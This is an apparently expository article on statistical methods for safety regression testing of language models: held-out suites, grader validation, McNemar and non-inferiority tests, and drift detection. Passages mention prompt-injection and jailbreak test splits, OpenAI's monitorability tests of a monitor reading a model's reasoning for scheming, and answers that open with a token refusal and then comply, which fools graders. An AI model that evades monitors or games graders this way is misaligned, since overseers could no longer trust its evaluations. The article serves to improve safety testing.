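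Difficult prompts also tend to be ambiguous. When Phang and colleagues filtered questions with stronger models, more of the remaining questions were ones on which human annotators had disagreed about the answer. Filtering with several models did not seem likely to solve this. Similarly, a safety suite may include prompts on which two policy experts disagree about whether the model should answer. Having people check for such disagreement before a prompt enters the suite is sensible, because otherwise a result may depend on the most disputable cases.

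### Keeping the test away from training

Even a well-chosen suite loses its value if the model overfits to it, doing well on the particular examples without learning the general behaviour. To guard against this, the developer can use a held-out set, whose prompts are kept from the team that trains the model. At Google, evaluators outside the development team run such tests and share high-level findings, but withhold the prompts "to prevent overfitting".

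A team can overfit to the test prompts without cheating. In the invented results for this suite, the candidate violated the policy on 21 self-harm prompts. The team should write new training examples of the same weakness and keep the test prompts out of the training data. If it trained on those 21 prompts, the next candidate would probably pass them, but nobody would know whether it handled other self-harm requests any better. Repeated testing causes a milder version of the problem. A team that trains ten versions and keeps the one with the best score has partly selected a version that happens to suit those prompts.

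Holding back part of the training data for testing is also not enough. OpenAI says that both of its prompt-injection tests for GPT-5.4 were "splits of the data we used for training", and so do not show how the model would handle new attacks. Suppose one program generates 10,000 attacks and the developer trains on 9,000 of them. The other 1,000 are new to the model but use the same tricks, so a high score shows only that the model has learned to resist those tricks. A low score is more informative, since a model that fails against familiar tricks is unlikely to do better against unfamiliar ones. GPT-5.4 improved on attacks hidden in email but became slightly worse on those delivered through function calls, where a model uses outside software.

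OpenAI separated test prompts from training data more strictly for GPT-6 Astra. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had not generated any training data. Other developers can do the same by splitting their data by attacker, author or technique instead of at random.

Engineers cannot easily fix a failure if the prompt that caused it is kept secret from them. One solution is to keep two sets of prompts for each category: an open set for finding and fixing faults, and a held-out set for the release decision. If the evaluators have to reveal a held-out prompt to explain a failure, they can move it to the open set and write a replacement.

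### Freezing and refreshing the suite

A regression test must use the same prompts for both models, which is a reason to freeze the suite. But frozen prompts become outdated as models learn to refuse them, attackers find new methods and governments pass new laws. *AIR-BENCH Live* is an attempt to automate the updates. Its software searches 16 policy and legislative sources for new rules, matches them to existing categories and proposes new categories where none fits. Language models then write, criticise and revise the prompts. The first update added 21 categories to the 314 in the 2024 version, including theft of model weights and violations of children's privacy.

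The update also rewrote the old prompts, which changed the scores unevenly. On English prompts, the average safety score of 14 models fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.69 to 0.49, while Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.61 to 0.64. Kimi K2 therefore went from scoring above Llama to scoring below it, although neither model had changed. A developer has to run the baseline again on the refreshed suite, because subtracting a constant from the old scores would not make them comparable with the new ones.

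When Anthropic changed an automated test of its cybersecurity safeguards by removing two tasks, adding seven and upgrading a grader, it reran three earlier models alongside Fable 5.1. Its new influence-operations suite needed the same care because Anthropic changed both the scenarios and the grading. Partial help towards a harmful goal now counts as harmful.

A developer can also refresh the prompts in stages, keeping a fixed core for long-term comparison and replacing the rest on a schedule. For one release, both models should answer the old and new versions of the prompt set. If the candidate looks worse only on the new version, either the old prompts missed a weakness or the new ones are faulty, and the team can read the answers to find out which.

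### Shortening the suite

Every addition makes the suite more expensive to run. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried to shorten six public benchmarks with a method from educational testing. Item response theory gives each model a safety level θ, and each prompt a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The probability of a safe answer is

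P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

When a model's safety level θ equals the prompt's difficulty, P is 0.5 and the prompt provides the most information about the model, which is a²P(1 − P). If P is 0.99, the same prompt provides only about a twenty-fifth as much, since the tester could have guessed the answer. An adaptive test estimates θ after each answer and then picks the most informative remaining prompt.

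On AIR-Bench 2024, six selected prompts per model, out of 5,694, ranked the models almost as the full benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). Six random prompts gave a correlation of 0.73. However, random selection did as well on HarmBench, and better on SafetyBench once the subsets were large.

A release gate has a different purpose from a ranking. Six prompts cannot test 314 categories, and the method treats safety as a single trait, while a regression often affects only one kind of harm. An adaptive test also gives the candidate and the baseline different prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed subsets, which avoid that problem, but only after discarding prompts on which nearly all the models had behaved alike. Those prompts do not help rank existing models, but a regression suite is meant to catch a candidate that answers a prompt unsafely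 when every earlier model answered it safely.

A fixed short version of the suite with prompts from every category is therefore better for frequent checks during training. The developer can then run the full suite on the candidate it intends to release.

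## Scoring the answers and checking the grader

Running 2,000 prompts on two models produces 4,000 answers for the grader to label. The grader's mistakes affect the violation rates, so the developer has to test the grader as well as the candidate.

### How a grader applies the policy

For each answer, the grader receives the user's request, the answer and a rubric, written instructions that turn the policy into questions. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric with two questions, whether the answer refuses the request and whether it supplies details that would help someone carry out the harm. Its instructions are to judge content and ignore tone, so an answer that begins by refusing and then supplies the details still counts as unsafe. The "firm note" that mentions where a colleague parks is such an answer.

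The rubric needs both questions because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. The first version of Mitra's Gemma study counted every non-refusal as a successful attack. The revised version counts only non-refusals that the grader also labelled harmful, and it shows that the old method overstated attack success two- to threefold. The old method also exaggerated the improvement from Gemma 1 to Gemma 2. Non-refusals fell by 13.9 percentage points, but harmful answers fell by only 2.3 points, a drop that chance could easily explain.

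Some answers are neither harmful nor a refusal. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran five benchmark suites on 26 small models and collected about 715,000 graded answers, each labelled harmful, safe or ambiguous. On HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, GPT-4o labelled 55% of the answers from 16 of these models ambiguous. It used that label more often when an answer was less fluent or strayed from the request. The average model's rank varied by about seven places depending on whether ambiguous answers counted as harmful, safe or something in between. On a set of short, blunt requests, only 6% of answers were ambiguous and the ranks hardly changed.

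Larger models produce far fewer ambiguous answers, so these answers matter most to teams that release small or heavily compressed models. If a candidate writes gibberish where the baseline refused, it has probably lost ability rather than safety. Reporting the share of ambiguous answers separately helps developers distinguish the two kinds of loss.

### Checking the grader against human labels

To validate a grader, people who know the policy label a sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. The developer then uses these labels to calculate the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of violating answers it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable answers it passes.

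Simple agreement, the share of answers on which the grader and the people give the same label, is a poor substitute. If 1% of answers violate the policy, a grader that never flags anything agrees with the people 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for this grader. When Mitra had a larger model check 52 answers, the two graders agreed on 96.2% of the refusal labels, but their kappa on harmfulness was only 0.15.

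An agreement figure also doesn't show what the graders disagree about. Shaik and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of Llama 3.1 405B and found that the two models agreed on 75% of HarmBench answers and 81% of answers to the blunt requests. But on the blunt requests, one model labeled an answer harmful and the other safe in 11% of cases, compared with 4% on HarmBench. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that agreement among model graders is not sufficient validation.

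In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open safety graders on 100 answers, half of which had been labelled harmful by a majority vote of three people. They then had another model rewrite the answers as stories. A person who relabelled the stories agreed with every original label, so a good grader should have done equally well on both versions.

| Grader | Sensitivity, original | Specificity, original | Sensitivity, stories | Specificity, stories |
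|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| WildGuard | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Each figure is based on 50 answers, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. WildGuard was the most accurate on the original answers, at 93%, but half the answers in that set were harmful. If it had the same error rates on a suite where 1% of answers violate the policy, it would flag almost 13% of all answers, and more than nine in ten of those flags would be false.

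A developer should therefore validate the grader on answers like those it will grade. This is difficult when violations are rare, because a random sample of 1,000 answers might contain only ten violations. The developer can add known violations from earlier releases or weaker models, though these may be easier to spot than the candidate model's. Reading only the flagged answers takes less time, but it reveals only the grader's false alarms, not the violations it missed.

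### How grader errors distort the comparison

If v is the true violation rate, the rate that the grader reports is, on average,

measured rate = sensitivity × v + (1 − specificity) × (1 − v).

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, which is better than any grader in the table above on specificity. The baseline violates the policy in 1% of its answers and the candidate in 2%. With 10,000 answers from each, the grader would on average produce these counts:

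| | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| True violations | 100 (1.0%) | 200 (2.0%) |
| Violations flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Acceptable answers flagged | 198 | 196 |
| *All flags* | 288 (2.9%) | 376 (3.8%) |

The number of violations doubles, but the number of flags rises by less than a third. About two thirds of the baseline's flags are false, because even a 2% error rate produces many false alarms when 99% of the answers are acceptable.

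Grader errors distort the difference in percentage points much less than the ratio. The difference shrinks only from 1.0 to 0.88, because the false alarms are nearly the same for both models and cancel out. This is a good reason to set the margin in points rather than as a ratio. In general, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is also a reason to avoid weak graders. For ShieldGemma on the original answers, the multiplier is 0.40, so a true rise of 2.4 points would appear as slightly less than one point and pass a one-point margin.

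A developer who knows the grader's error rates can reverse the distortion. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the baseline, this gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88, or 1%.

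Errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity carry over into the corrected rate. Suppose the developer estimated the specificity of 0.98 from 200 acceptable answers, of which the grader wrongly flagged four. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%, so the baseline's corrected rate could be from zero to about 2.6%. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for both this uncertainty and the uncertainty from the test itself. Their formula implies that when violations are rare, most of the human labelling should go to acceptable answers, because small errors in specificity affect the corrected rate far more than small errors in sensitivity.

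### When the grader changes between runs

False alarms cancel only if they are equally common in both runs. Suppose the developer graded the baseline, then updated the grader before grading the candidate, and the update lowered the grader's specificity from 0.98 to 0.97. If both models violate the policy in 1% of their answers, the measured violation rate would still rise from 2.9% to 3.9%. With the old grader, a candidate that violated the policy twice as often as the baseline would have measured slightly lower, at 3.8%.

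In Larsen's data, two graders, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the same 35,005 answers from two models. Llama labelled 5.6% of the answers as complying with the harmful request, and Claude labelled 8.3%. A developer who switched graders from Llama to Claude would have seen the measured compliance rate rise by almost half, even though the answers were the same.

Rewording the rubric can change the scores even more. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a grading prompt with the same definition of harm and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader for all of them. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate on HarmBench ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions. Most of the variation came from surface wording, such as calling the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator". The harmful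 rate for copyright varied by up to 39.6 points, while the rate for harassment did not change because the grader found no harmful answers there under any wording. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which version was most accurate.

Rerunning the baseline with every candidate therefore keeps the comparison fair only if the developer grades both sets of answers with the same grader, rubric and settings on the same date. The date matters because hosted graders can change without notice.

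The developer can also monitor the grader directly. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current grader regularly rescore a fixed set of "anchor" answers with human labels. Because the answers stay the same, if their scores shift, the grader must have changed. In Li's tests, which used quality scores and not safety labels, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. Detecting smaller shifts requires a large anchor set. Even with 500 acceptable answers, a fall in specificity from 0.98 to 0.97 would add only about five false flags.

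A new grader can fail in ways that an average over the anchors hides. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced three graders of machine-learning research proposals with their successors. One new grader, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific comment on each. Zhang and Yang suggest auditing about 200 grader calls before any switch. The audit checks first whether the new grader still separates good items from bad, then whether it has reordered them, and finally whether it has simply become stricter or more lenient. Recalibrating the scores can fix only a change in strictness.

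### When the grader makes more mistakes on one model

Using the same grader for both models is necessary but does not guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose the baseline violates the policy in 2% of its answers and the candidate in 3%. The candidate wraps its violations in polite warnings, so the grader catches only 60% of them, compared with 90% of the baseline's. If the grader's specificity is 0.98 for both models, the measured violation rates are 3.8% for the baseline and 3.7% for the candidate, which hides the regression.

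Adding text around a harmful answer can make a grader pass it. Zhou and colleagues took 300 harmful answers and added a sentence or two before or after each, leaving the answer itself unchanged. A token refusal in front made GPT-4o-mini pass 19.9% of the harmful answers that it had previously caught, while Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only 0.4%. Llama Guard 4, a model built to detect unsafe content, passed 12.3% when the added text claimed that the material was for a university course. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, another purpose-built grader, the added text changed no more verdicts than regrading the unchanged answers did.

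These additions were deliberately misleading, and the general-purpose graders were small or mid-sized, so a stronger grader may do better on ordinary answers. Plain disclaimers had much less effect, at most 2.8% with any grader. But a candidate might learn to open with a refusal and then comply, and the developer should know in advance whether its grader can score such answers correctly.

Grading each answer three times and taking the majority barely helped, reducing GPT-4o-mini's figure from 19.9% to 18.2%. The original rubric already warned that an answer can refuse and then comply. A shorter rubric still cut the figure to 1.7% by telling the grader to ignore framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) reports that high agreement with people does not guarantee that a grader will resist such tricks. A developer can test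 for this resistance separately by adding disclaimers and token refusals to answers that people have already labelled, then checking whether the grader's verdicts change.

A grader's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that graders validated on one model's outputs became less accurate on other models' answers to adversarial prompts, and that many performed close to chance. The correction formula can then make the results worse if the developer uses one set of error rates for both models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. With Mistral Large as the grader, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using a shared correction gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate. The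 developer therefore needs human labels for answers from both the baseline and the candidate, at least until it has evidence that the grader's error rates are similar for both.

Grader errors can create a false regression as well as hide a real one. OpenAI tested how well another model, the monitor, could detect misbehaviour by reading GPT-5.4 Thinking's written reasoning, a property it calls monitorability. A separate grader checked GPT-5.4 Thinking's final answers for misbehaviour, and the score depended on how often the monitor's verdicts matched the grader's. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored somewhat lower than GPT-5 Thinking overall and much lower on two tests.

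When OpenAI's staff read the mismatched cases, they found that the two graders often applied different criteria. In a test of scheming, the monitor flagged anything broadly suspicious, while the answer grader counted only one particular failure. In the other test, the monitor flagged reasoning that openly used a planted hint, but this counted as a false alarm because the answer grader detected no effect of the hint on the final answer. In April 2026, OpenAI concluded that much of the measured fall probably came from these mismatches, although it could not rule out a real decline. It said it would drop both tests from future system cards until it had fixed them.

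OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company published the poor result along with its reasons for doubting it. Still, a developer that examines its graders only after a bad result will remove errors that make the candidate look worse and keep those that make it look better. People should read a sample of disputed and passing answers at every release, even when the candidate passes.

### How much the answers vary from run to run

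Even with a perfect grader, results would vary from day to day because the model's answers change. Larsen ran each harmful prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The table shows the percentage of prompts at each temperature that received more than one label across the five seeds.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
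| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

A model's answers can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where it is meant to always choose the most likely next word. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change a word, and the rest of the answer then differs too. Qwen 2.5 produced identical text in all five runs for only 17.6% of the prompts.

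Some of the variation comes from the grader. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 prompts, but the grader labelled those answers inconsistently for nine of them. Larsen ran this grader at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably made it less consistent. A lower temperature helps, but Zhou and colleagues ran all their graders at 0 and one, DeepSeek-Chat, still gave inconsistent verdicts on 4.8% of answers. A developer can measure how much of the variation is due to the grader by grading a sample of saved answers several times.

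The choice of labels also affects how many prompts appear unstable. Across all seeds and temperatures, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label under Larsen's three-way scheme. The figure falls to 17.8% if "partial" answers count as violations and to 11.4% if they count as safe. Copyright requests were by far the least stable, perhaps because it is unclear how much quotation is harmful. None of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable by Larsen's measure.

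A changed label on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a regression. Over hundreds of prompts, many of these changes cancel out, so one answer per prompt can give a fair estimate of the category's violation rate. Several answers per prompt make the estimate steadier and help the team see which prompts now get worse answers. Larsen recommends at least three, and more at high temperatures, to identify a prompt's usual label.

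To estimate a violation rate, however, the developer should average the labels instead of taking the majority. Suppose a model violates the policy on one prompt 20% of the time. A majority vote over five answers would record no violation about 94% of the time, even though one in five users who sent that prompt would receive a harmful answer.

The developer should also test at the temperature users will get. Temperature 0 gives steadier results, but users may never run the model at that setting. Whatever the settings, the two models' results will differ somewhat by chance, so the developer needs a statistical test to judge whether the measured difference is larger than chance would explain.

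## Telling a real regression from noise

Suppose a suite includes 500 prompts about fraud. The baseline violates the policy on 10 of them and the candidate on 18, so the violation rate rises from 2.0% to 3.6%. The candidate may be less safe, or the increase may be due to chance. The totals alone are a poor guide to which is true, because they leave out how the two models did on each prompt.

| | Candidate acceptable | Candidate violates |
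|---|---|---|
| Baseline acceptable | 478 | 12 |
| Baseline violates | 4 | 6 |

### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

The standard error is roughly how far the measured change would typically fall from the true one if the developer repeated the test with fresh prompts of the same kind. If each model had answered its own separate set of 500 prompts, the standard error of the change would be

√(0.020 × 0.980 / 500 + 0.036 × 0.964 / 500) = 0.0104,

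or about 1.0 percentage point. But both models answered the same prompts. The developer can therefore give each prompt a score of +1 if only the candidate violates the policy, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 if the two agree. The average score is (12 − 4) / 500, which is the same rise of 1.6 points, but its standard error is smaller:

√((16/500 − 0.016²) / 500) = 0.0080,

or about 0.8 points. Pairing helps because some prompts are hard for both models. If a fresh set happened to contain more of these, both violation rates would rise together and the difference would barely move.

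Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced this method to language model evaluation when most published scores had no error bars. Miller noted that the gain from pairing requires no extra prompts, and this gain can be large. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard and found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many prompts as an unpaired one.

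The developer can use McNemar's test to find out how easily chance could produce this result. The test excludes the 484 prompts on which the models agree. If the models are equally safe, each of the 16 disagreements is like a fair coin toss, and the probability that 12 or more go against the candidate is 2,517 / 65,536, or 0.038. This one-sided p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so on this test alone the regression is statistically significant.

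Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used the same test to check whether compressed models had become less accurate. They first reran Llama 3.1 8B unchanged, then on different hardware and software. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, with no significant loss of accuracy. In one compressed copy, 8.7% of answers changed, and it was no less accurate either. The number of changed answers is therefore weak evidence of a regression. The evidence that matters is more answers changing from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With about 20,000 questions, the test could detect a fall in accuracy as small as 0.3 points.

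A confidence interval gives the range of true changes that fit the data. The usual 95% interval, the measured change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs here from roughly 0 to 3.2 points, so the candidate could be about as safe as the baseline, or its violation rate could have more than doubled.

Even this interval is slightly too narrow. Its lower end is 0.04, just above zero, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.077, which is not significant. The results differ because the interval assumes a bell curve, which is a good approximation only with plenty of data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that such 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, they recommend other methods, such as the Wilson interval for a single model's score. The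 fraud category has 500 prompts, but the models differ on only 16 of them, so an exact test is safer.

### Many categories, many false alarms

If a candidate is exactly as safe as the baseline in 14 independent categories and the developer tests each category at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. A developer who investigates every significant regression would therefore investigate false alarms in about half of such releases.

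The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 14 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 14, or about 0.0036, so the fraud result of 0.038 is no longer significant. To be significant, at least 14 of the 16 disagreements would have to go against the candidate.

Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to combine the categories into one verdict. The first pools all the disagreements, which works well when a model has become slightly worse everywhere but can hide a regression in one category. The second takes the category whose drop looks most significant and compares it with simulations of how large the biggest drop would be by chance. The third, Fisher's method, combines the p-values from all the categories and falls between the other two. The largest-drop test is probably the most useful for a safety suite, because regressions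 are often confined to one kind of harm.

All these corrections reduce false alarms but make real regressions harder to detect. The fraud result was significant when the suite had one category but not when it had 14, although the candidate's answers about fraud were the same. If the gate blocks only significant regressions, a developer can make it easier to pass by adding categories or using fewer prompts. With a quarter as many prompts and the same proportions, there would be four disagreements, split three to one, and the p-value would be 0.31.

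### Why "no significant regression" does not mean "no worse"

In McNemar's test, the developer assumes that the two models are equally safe unless the data show otherwise, and a small test seldom provides enough evidence to reject that assumption. In a non-inferiority test, the developer assumes that the candidate is worse than the baseline by at least a chosen margin, and releases it only if the data rule this out. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, explain how medical researchers use this kind of test to decide whether a new drug is "not unacceptably worse" than an existing one.

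The developer calculates the highest change that is still plausible and checks that it is below the margin. Because only one direction matters, a test at the 5% level uses 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. For the fraud category, the upper limit is 1.6 + 1.645 × 0.80, or 2.9 points. This is above a one-point margin, so the candidate fails, even though the same data showed no significant regression after the Bonferroni correction.

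*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compared three release rules in a simulation with 512 examples per category. The new model was truly 2.2 points worse in one category, just beyond a two-point margin, and better in all the others. The table shows how often each rule released this model, and how the fraud category would do under a one-point margin.

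| Rule | Fraud category | Wrong releases, 1 category | Wrong releases, 32 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release if the measured change is within the margin | 1.6, fail | 41.2% | 40.9% |
| Release unless the change is significantly beyond the margin | 0.3, pass | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| Release only if the upper limit is within the margin | 2.9, fail | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The simulation is deliberately severe, because a change of 2.2 points is hard to distinguish from one of 2.0. Any of these rules would catch a much larger regression more easily. Still, the Bonferroni correction makes the second rule more permissive as categories are added. The non-inferiority rule doesn't need that correction when every category has to pass, because an unsafe candidate can be released only if the category that got worse falsely passes. The chance of that is at most 5%, however many other categories there are.

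The four-category example in which self-harm and over-refusal failed used the first rule, which compares each measured change directly with the margin. Harassment would also pass the stricter rule, because the candidate did better than the baseline on eleven prompts and worse on six, which gives an upper limit of 0.4 points. Violent extremism, where the candidate had one more violation than the baseline, would fail if the models disagreed on more than five prompts.

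With a large enough test, a candidate can be significantly less safe than the baseline and still pass a one-point margin. This happens if, for example, the confidence interval for the drop in safety runs from 0.2 to 0.8 points, which is entirely above zero but below the margin. Schumi and Wittes describe the same situation in drug trials. A developer should therefore report the interval as well as the pass.

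The 5% guarantee also covers only a candidate chosen before the test. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 slightly unsafe candidates and released any that passed. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of candidates cut that rate to 3.0%. The developer can instead choose the best candidate on one set of prompts and then test it once on a held-out set.

### How a poor test can make passing easier

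Schumi and Wittes warn that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". If a hospital mixes up the drugs so that both groups receive the same blend, the new drug will look no worse than the old one. Grader errors can hide a regression in a similar way, since they usually shrink the measured difference. A saturated category can also hide one, because even a much weaker candidate might pass it.

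Adding easy prompts can turn a failure into a pass. Suppose the developer adds 1,500 fraud prompts that both models always answer acceptably. There are still 12 prompts on which only the candidate commits a violation and four on which only the baseline does, so McNemar's p-value remains 0.038. But the rise is now 8 in 2,000, or 0.4 points, with an upper limit of 0.7, so the candidate passes the one-point margin even though its answers to the original 500 prompts haven't changed. A margin in percentage points is therefore meaningful only for a particular mix of prompts, and the developer should reconsider it whenever that mix changes.

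### How many prompts a category needs

A non-inferiority test also fails good candidates when it has too few prompts. If the 16 disagreements about fraud had split eight and eight, the two models would have the same number of violations, but the upper limit would be 1.3 points and the candidate would fail.

The chance that an acceptable candidate passes is called the power of the test. To choose the number of prompts, the developer needs the margin, the desired power and an estimate of d, the share of prompts on which the two models will disagree. For small changes, the number of prompts is approximately

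n = (z₁ + z₂)² × d / (margin − true change)².

Here z₁ is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power or 1.282 for 90%. Past releases can supply an estimate of d. The table gives the number of prompts needed for 80% power when the candidate is exactly as safe as the baseline.

| Margin | Models disagree on 1.6% | Models disagree on 3.2% | Models disagree on 6.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
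| 0.5 points | 3,957 | 7,914 | 15,828 |
| 1 point | 990 | 1,979 | 3,957 |
| 2 points | 248 | 495 | 990 |

The fraud models disagreed on 3.2% of prompts, so a one-point margin requires about 2,000 prompts, four times as many as the developer had. Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. The number also quadruples if the candidate is truly half a point worse, because only half of the one-point margin is left to allow for noise.

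These figures are for one category. If 14 independent categories each have 80% power, a candidate as safe as the baseline has about a 4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of passing all of them. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 98.4% power in each category, which takes about 4,600 prompts per category and 64,000 in the whole suite. Testing a candidate that is clearly safer than the baseline takes far fewer prompts.

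Zhang and colleagues also give a stricter formula that makes no assumption about how often the models disagree. It would require even more data, about 180,000 prompts for one category with a one-point margin and 80% power. Their own experiment on images of handwritten digits had only 35 to 37 images per digit, too few even for a three-point margin. Every proposed update failed, including some from a second round of training that improved average accuracy.

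Asking for several answers to each prompt can help, though with diminishing returns. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that 198 questions could reliably detect fell from 13.2 to 7.5 points when each model answered every question ten times instead of once. But extra answers remove only the noise from the model's sampling, so they cannot make up for having too few prompts. Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for extra answers, and Miller shows that it can make scores vary more from question to question.

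Ready-made calculators can underestimate how many prompts a paired comparison needs. Kotawala tried five on the same comparison, which needed 1,028 prompts. Three gave 515, about half the number needed, when the user made the easy mistake of applying a common shortcut for paired data to a formula meant for separate samples.

The formulas also assume that the prompts are independent, but a suite often contains the same request in several wordings or languages. Anthropic's 160 influence-operation conversations, for example, come from 16 scenarios. Suppose the 500 fraud prompts were 100 scenarios in five wordings each, and each model behaved identically on all five. The developer would have only 100 independent observations, and the standard error would be 1.8 points instead of 0.8. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping multiplied the standard error by 1.9 on a maths test translated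 into several languages, and by three on a reading test with many questions per passage.

To correct for this, the developer can calculate the standard error from whole scenarios instead of single prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for grouped data, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired, grouped and multiple comparisons.

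### Small declines that add up

A candidate that passes a non-inferiority test may still be slightly worse than the baseline. If it then becomes the baseline for the next release, the losses can accumulate. With a margin of half a percentage point, ten releases could each pass and together raise the violation rate from 2% to nearly 7%.

Clinical researchers call this bio-creep. In an example from Schumi and Wittes, one trial finds drug B not much worse than drug A, and a later trial finds drug C not much worse than B. If the margins are wide, C may be no better than a placebo.

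Bio-creep is possible but not inevitable. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated series of eleven trials. The first compared a drug with a placebo, and each of the next ten tested whether a new drug kept at least half the benefit of the current standard. When each drug's effect stayed the same from one trial to the next, at most 6% of the series led to the approval of an ineffective drug. The figure reached 16% when the share of patients who responded to the drugs shrank steadily, and 48% when the analysis also ignored uncertainty about how well the standard worked.

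These percentages do not carry over to language models. In the main simulations, a new drug replaced the standard only if its estimated benefit was higher, a safeguard that model releases may lack. A developer usually makes every new release the next baseline, even one that did slightly worse. But developers also train each new model to be safer, so some releases will undo earlier losses.

Keeping a fixed older model as a second baseline limits how far small losses can add up over successive releases. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, similarly recommends tying the margin partly to the original placebo trials of the reference drug. Zhang and colleagues suggest either comparing every release with a fixed reference or setting a total allowance for decline over many releases. For example, a candidate might have to be within half a point of the current model and within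 one point of the model from two years ago. Steady losses of half a point would reach that second limit after two releases.

This second comparison needs its own sample size. Models several generations apart will probably disagree on more prompts, so the developer may need a larger suite to keep the same power. The developer also has to keep a working copy of the older model to rerun it alongside each candidate.

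### Watching for change between releases

All the tests so far assume that the developer fixes the number of prompts in advance, which is inconvenient for someone checking a live model every day. If they calculate a p-value after every 100 prompts and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05, each additional check increases the overall probability of a false alarm.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this with a method called testing by betting. The original model and the current one answer the same prompts, and a scoring program gives each pair of answers scores b and b′ between 0 and 1, for toxicity for example. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two sets of scores differ. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier prompts how to place the bets. For each new prompt, the gambler's wealth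 changes by the factor

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

The tolerance, ε, is the largest difference between the two sets of scores that the auditor will accept. If the true difference is no larger than ε, the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1, and the chance that their actual wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor reports a change as soon as the gambler's wealth reaches 20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks and whenever they stop.

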